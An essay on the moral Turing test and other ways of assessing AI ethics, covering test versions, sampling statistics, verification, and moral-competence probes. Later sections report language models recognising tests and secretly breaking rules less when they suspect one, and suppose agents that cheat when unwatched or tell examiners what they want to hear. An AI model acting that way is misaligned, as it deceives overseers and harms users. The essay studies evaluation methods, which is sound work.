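In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested restricting the conversation to morality. The judge would only have to compare the answers, so the test could be used even though people disagree about which ethical theory is right.

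They also described a version based on actions, because someone can talk well about morality and behave badly. The judge reads paired descriptions of real, morally significant actions by a person and a machine, with every clue to their identity removed. But a machine that always behaved better than people would be easy to recognise, and would fail. To avoid this, they proposed a comparative version in which the judge says whether one agent is less moral than the other, and the machine passes unless the judge picks it as the less moral one. For example, one agent may have noticed that a customer had paid twice and returned the money the same day, while the other returned it only after a complaint. If the machine was the one that returned it the same day, it does well on this pair even if the judge guesses that it is a machine.

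The result of a moral Turing test can depend on which version is used. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, a model that has since had several successors. Participants who did not know the source rated the model's evaluations more highly than the people's, but when asked to identify the source, they did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore did well on the comparative version of the test but failed the imitation version with the same answers.

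In the versions based on imitation, a short test favours the machine, because it passes if the judge does no better than chance. If a judge can identify the machine 60 per cent of the time, her score would not be significantly better than chance, by the usual statistical standard, in about 87 per cent of tests with 20 pairs and about 14 per cent of tests with 200 pairs.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that talk and descriptions of actions are both the wrong things to judge. Someone can correctly say that helping people is good and never help anyone. They distinguish the ability to call an action right or wrong from the ability to act rightly, and argue that the test measures only the first. This is true of the version based on conversation, but less convincing against the version based on actions, because the machine must have done the things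 described. Courts also judge conduct from descriptions. The main risk is that whoever writes the descriptions leaves out something important. The prisoner's dilemma avoids this risk because the record contains every move, but only by reducing conduct to a choice between two moves.

In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) argues that passing the test is enough to show that an artificial intelligence acts morally, though one that fails may also act morally. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot contrasted the moral test with Turing's own in an article later that year, and Bohn replied in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

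To be sufficient, a test of this kind needs something like the following premises:

1. Acting morally means doing the right things, whatever the motive.
2. People behave, and judge behaviour, well enough to set the standard.
3. An agent that behaves well in the test will behave well elsewhere.
4. The agent does not treat the test differently from real life.

A tournament or a set of games needs the same premises, except that the second then concerns the people who choose the scoring rule.

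### The honest shopkeeper

The classic objection to the first premise comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even children, the same price because it is good for business. Kant thought that the shopkeeper acts as duty requires, but that his honesty has no moral worth because he does not act from duty.

Brey (2014) similarly requires that moral agents' intentions and actions be guided by moral considerations, which takes an ability to reason about what is right. Stahl (2004) used the moral Turing test to argue that computers of the time could not capture the meaning of information, and so could reflect on morality at most in a very basic sense. If either is right, a program could do everything a good person would do and still not act morally.

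Motives matter even though the child gets the right change whatever the shopkeeper's motive, because they affect what an agent will do when circumstances change. The table compares three shopkeepers who all treat their regular customers honestly.

| Situation | Cares about customers | Protects his reputation | Always charges the marked price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular customer who checks her change | Honest | Honest | Honest |
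| A tourist who can't count the coins and won't return | Honest | Overcharges | Honest |
| A misprinted label that shows ten times the usual price | Corrects it | Corrects it if someone might notice | Charges it |

An examiner could tell these shopkeepers apart by seeing all three situations, but not by seeing only the first. Games allow similar comparisons. A player who cooperates in a round it knows is the last probably either has some reason other than prudence or has not thought ahead.

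This reply does not fully answer the objection. A fourth shopkeeper might treat the tourist well because he likes to think of himself as honest, and a fifth because he suspects that the tourist is an inspector. The examiner can keep inventing situations that separate such motives, but some differences in motive may never affect behaviour. Those differences matter to people who want to know whether an agent deserves praise, but much less to a hospital choosing software. Antipov (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test*, similarly concludes that the test can show that a system is ethically safe but not that it is a moral agent.

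In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* (2011), Anthony Beavers fears that even this limited use of behaviour would change what people mean by morality, as has happened with the word "thinking". He calls his phone smart without meaning that it is thoughtful, insightful or wise, and he worries that these older ideas have no place in a computational account of thought. Beavers argues that if machines can be moral without conscience or intention, people may come to see both as unnecessary for morality in general. This is a good reason to word claims about programs carefully. For example, a certificate could state that a program returned overpayments in 998 of 1,000 trials, without calling the program ethical.

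### Imitating people

The second premise makes people the standard, and people have faults. Suppose most receptionists at a clinic ask patients with foreign accents for proof of insurance twice and ask everyone else once. A program that did the same would be indistinguishable from them. It would also pass the comparative version, because it would treat patients no worse than the receptionists do. A judge who shared their prejudice might not notice the unequal treatment.

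Faults shared by a whole society cause the most trouble for Bohn's view. A judge in a slave-owning town in 1750 might have thought it immoral to hide a runaway slave, and so would have failed a machine that hid one and passed a machine that handed one over. Bohn can accept the failure, since failing proves nothing on his view. The pass is a counterexample unless he requires better judges.

The same problem arises with large surveys of public opinion. In MIT's Moral Machine experiment, members of the public chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In a summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the experiment engaged the public with moral questions about AI, but warns against reducing ethics to copying what the majority does.

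One remedy is to compare the machine with unusually good people, such as a clinic's fairest receptionist. But whoever picks her needs a view about what fairness requires, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary. A panel of judges from different backgrounds would catch some prejudices without anyone settling on a theory, but it would miss those that the whole panel shared.

Imitation also rewards deceit. If the judge asks, "Have you ever let down a friend?", a machine can hide what it is only by inventing a friend. The comparative version avoids this because it allows the judge to know which agent is the machine. It is therefore much better for testing ethics, although judges who dislike machines may give the machine lower marks.

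### From a few cases to all of them

The third premise is that an agent's behaviour in a test is evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Most people make a similar inference from a driving test, which lasts less than an hour, to how someone will drive for decades. One reason to doubt the premise, already seen in games, is that no list of opponents can bring out every response.

An examiner who sees 1,000 actions and no violation can be 95 per cent confident that the agent violates the rule in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such cases. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, she needs about three million actions without a violation. These figures assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the agent will meet in use. Three million polite conversations in English would be weak evidence of how a program treats an angry customer who writes in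 Vietnamese.

A hospital can hire a nurse without such proof, after an interview, a few references and a check of her qualifications, because it already knows a great deal about how people behave. Someone who has treated patients kindly for ten years is unlikely to start poisoning those whose names begin with a certain letter. A program could have a fault as strange as that, because of a programmer's mistake or an odd pattern in its training examples. A program can also deal with far more people than a nurse does. If it serves ten million customers a day and cheats one in a million, it cheats ten people every day.

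### Verifying the design

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected the moral Turing test in 2016, partly because a machine could pass it by deception or with inadequate reasoning. They proposed verification instead, arguing that designers should build systems whose reasoning people can follow, hold to account and use to reliably predict how the system will perform.

Tit for Tat is nice, meaning that it never defects first, and this can be proved from its code. It cannot defect in the first round, and in any later round it defects only if the other player has just defected. Its first defection must therefore come after one by the other player. This holds against every possible opponent and in games of any length, which no number of observed games could prove. The proof assumes that the machine carries out the code correctly.

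A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Proving that a pricing program always responds to a price cut within a day would reassure a rival but would not show how the program treats customers. Designers still have to decide what the system owes to whom. They may get it wrong, but others can challenge their decision because it is written down.

Arnold and Scheutz's proposal works best for systems with explicit rules, which a neural network lacks. Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not determine the action. An examiner can test this by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes, as Fish and colleagues did with GPT-4's plans for setting prices.

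Designers can also put a small, explicit program around the learned one. Suppose a language model buys supplies for a school, and every payment must go through a checker that refuses any sum over £500, any supplier who is not on an approved list, and any second payment of the same invoice. Engineers can verify the checker as thoroughly as they can verify Tit for Tat, and its guarantee holds whatever the model has learned. But nobody knows how to write an equally simple checker to stop the model from misleading a supplier about a rival's offer. Verification can therefore completely rule out some kinds of harm from a learned system, but others have to be tested for.

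Records of how a company trained a system are weaker evidence. They show what the company rewarded, and an examiner may find that it rewarded the wrong thing, but they do not prove that the system learned what the company intended.

### Recognising a test

The fourth premise can fail even for a program with no motives. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road they could emit nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen's engineers intended this deception, but a system that learns could develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded good behaviour during tests.

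Language models can recognise tests too. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported on training intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. After the training, the models secretly broke rules much less often. However, they often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this belief reduced secret rule-breaking. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

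A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the examiner sees misconduct in

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

of them. If the company then trains the model and it learns only to recognise tests better, so that it spots nine in ten, she sees

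0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

Misconduct seems to have fallen by almost two thirds, but the model treats its users exactly as before. The examiner could look only at tests where the model did not mention being tested, but the model may recognise some of those tests too.

The prisoner's dilemma is especially easy to recognise. Many books and articles describe it, often with Axelrod's scoring and advice, and a language model's training data probably included a good number of them. A company that wanted a certificate could also train its model directly on the game. An examiner would learn more by testing the same conflict of interests in an ordinary task, such as one where two purchasing agents have to share a limited delivery slot every week.

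Checks during real use would also help. An agent that cannot tell which of its dealings inspectors will examine has to behave well in all of them to be safe. Suppose it gains 1 point by cheating undetected and loses 20 if caught, and inspectors examine one case in ten. Cheating then brings an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points. Like Kant's shopkeeper, the agent would be honest out of self-interest, and only as long as it could not identify the unwatched cases. That may be good enough for many purposes, since people also rely on audits and ticket inspectors, but it is a poor basis for trusting an agent that is much better at detecting inspections than its inspectors are at hiding them.

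### Sensitivity to reasons

In 2026 the philosopher Julia Haas and her colleagues proposed assessing language models for moral competence, which they define as producing appropriate output because of the considerations that make it appropriate. They distinguish this from moral performance, which requires only that the output be appropriate. They argue that competence is a better basis for predicting what a model will do and deciding how far to trust it.

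An examiner can test for such sensitivity by changing one feature of a case at a time. Suppose a nurse asks a model whether she may tell a patient's brother the diagnosis, and the right answer is no because the patient has not agreed.

| Change to the case | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| The patient has given permission | Yes |
| The patient is unconscious, and his brother has legal authority to decide for him | Yes |
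| The brother has a different name | No |
| The question lists the two options in the opposite order | No |

A model that always answered no would be right in three of the five cases, counting the original. Its score of 60 per cent would be hard to interpret alone, but the pattern of its answers would show that the patient's permission makes no difference to the model. The same method works in games. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number, as Huynh and colleagues did, should not change a model's moves, but whether the other player defected by accident should.

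Because a model may imitate moral reasoning from its training data without understanding it, Haas and colleagues recommend tests that try to expose such imitation. A suitable case would resemble a familiar wrong but lack what makes it wrong. For example, a woman takes £10 from her grandmother's purse every Friday because her grandmother has asked her to pay the window cleaner. A model that condemns her is probably reacting to wording that resembles a description of theft rather than to the facts.

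Asking a model for its reasons is less reliable than changing the cases it judges. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* (2021) based its criteria on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development and tested them on Korean children aged about ten. Kohlberg had asked people whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and classified them by the reasons they gave, not by whether they approved. Mentioning prison put someone at an early stage, and appealing to a universal right to life put them at a late one. Unlike most ten-year-olds, a language model may well have been trained on Kohlberg's work, and it could produce reasons from any stage on request. Changing the cases avoids this problem because the examiner looks at which facts affect the answer, not which ones the model mentions.

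People also disagree about which considerations are relevant. In some families everyone expects a brother to know a diagnosis, and a rule that treats the patient's permission as decisive may seem cold to them. Haas and colleagues list this pluralism as one of the main difficulties for models used worldwide. An examiner can reduce the difficulty by starting with changes that nearly everyone would judge the same way, such as changing the brother's name.

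Moral competence concerns reasons, but this way of assessing it still relies on behaviour, because the examiner infers what affects the model from its answers to many related cases. The number of cases is finite, and the model may recognise them as a test. A model that aimed only to please the examiner would also respond to permission and ignore names, because it would expect her to approve. To detect this, she could say that she sees no need for a patient's permission and then ask about the brother again. If the model now tells the nurse to go ahead, it was responding to the examiner's opinion and not to the patient's right to decide.
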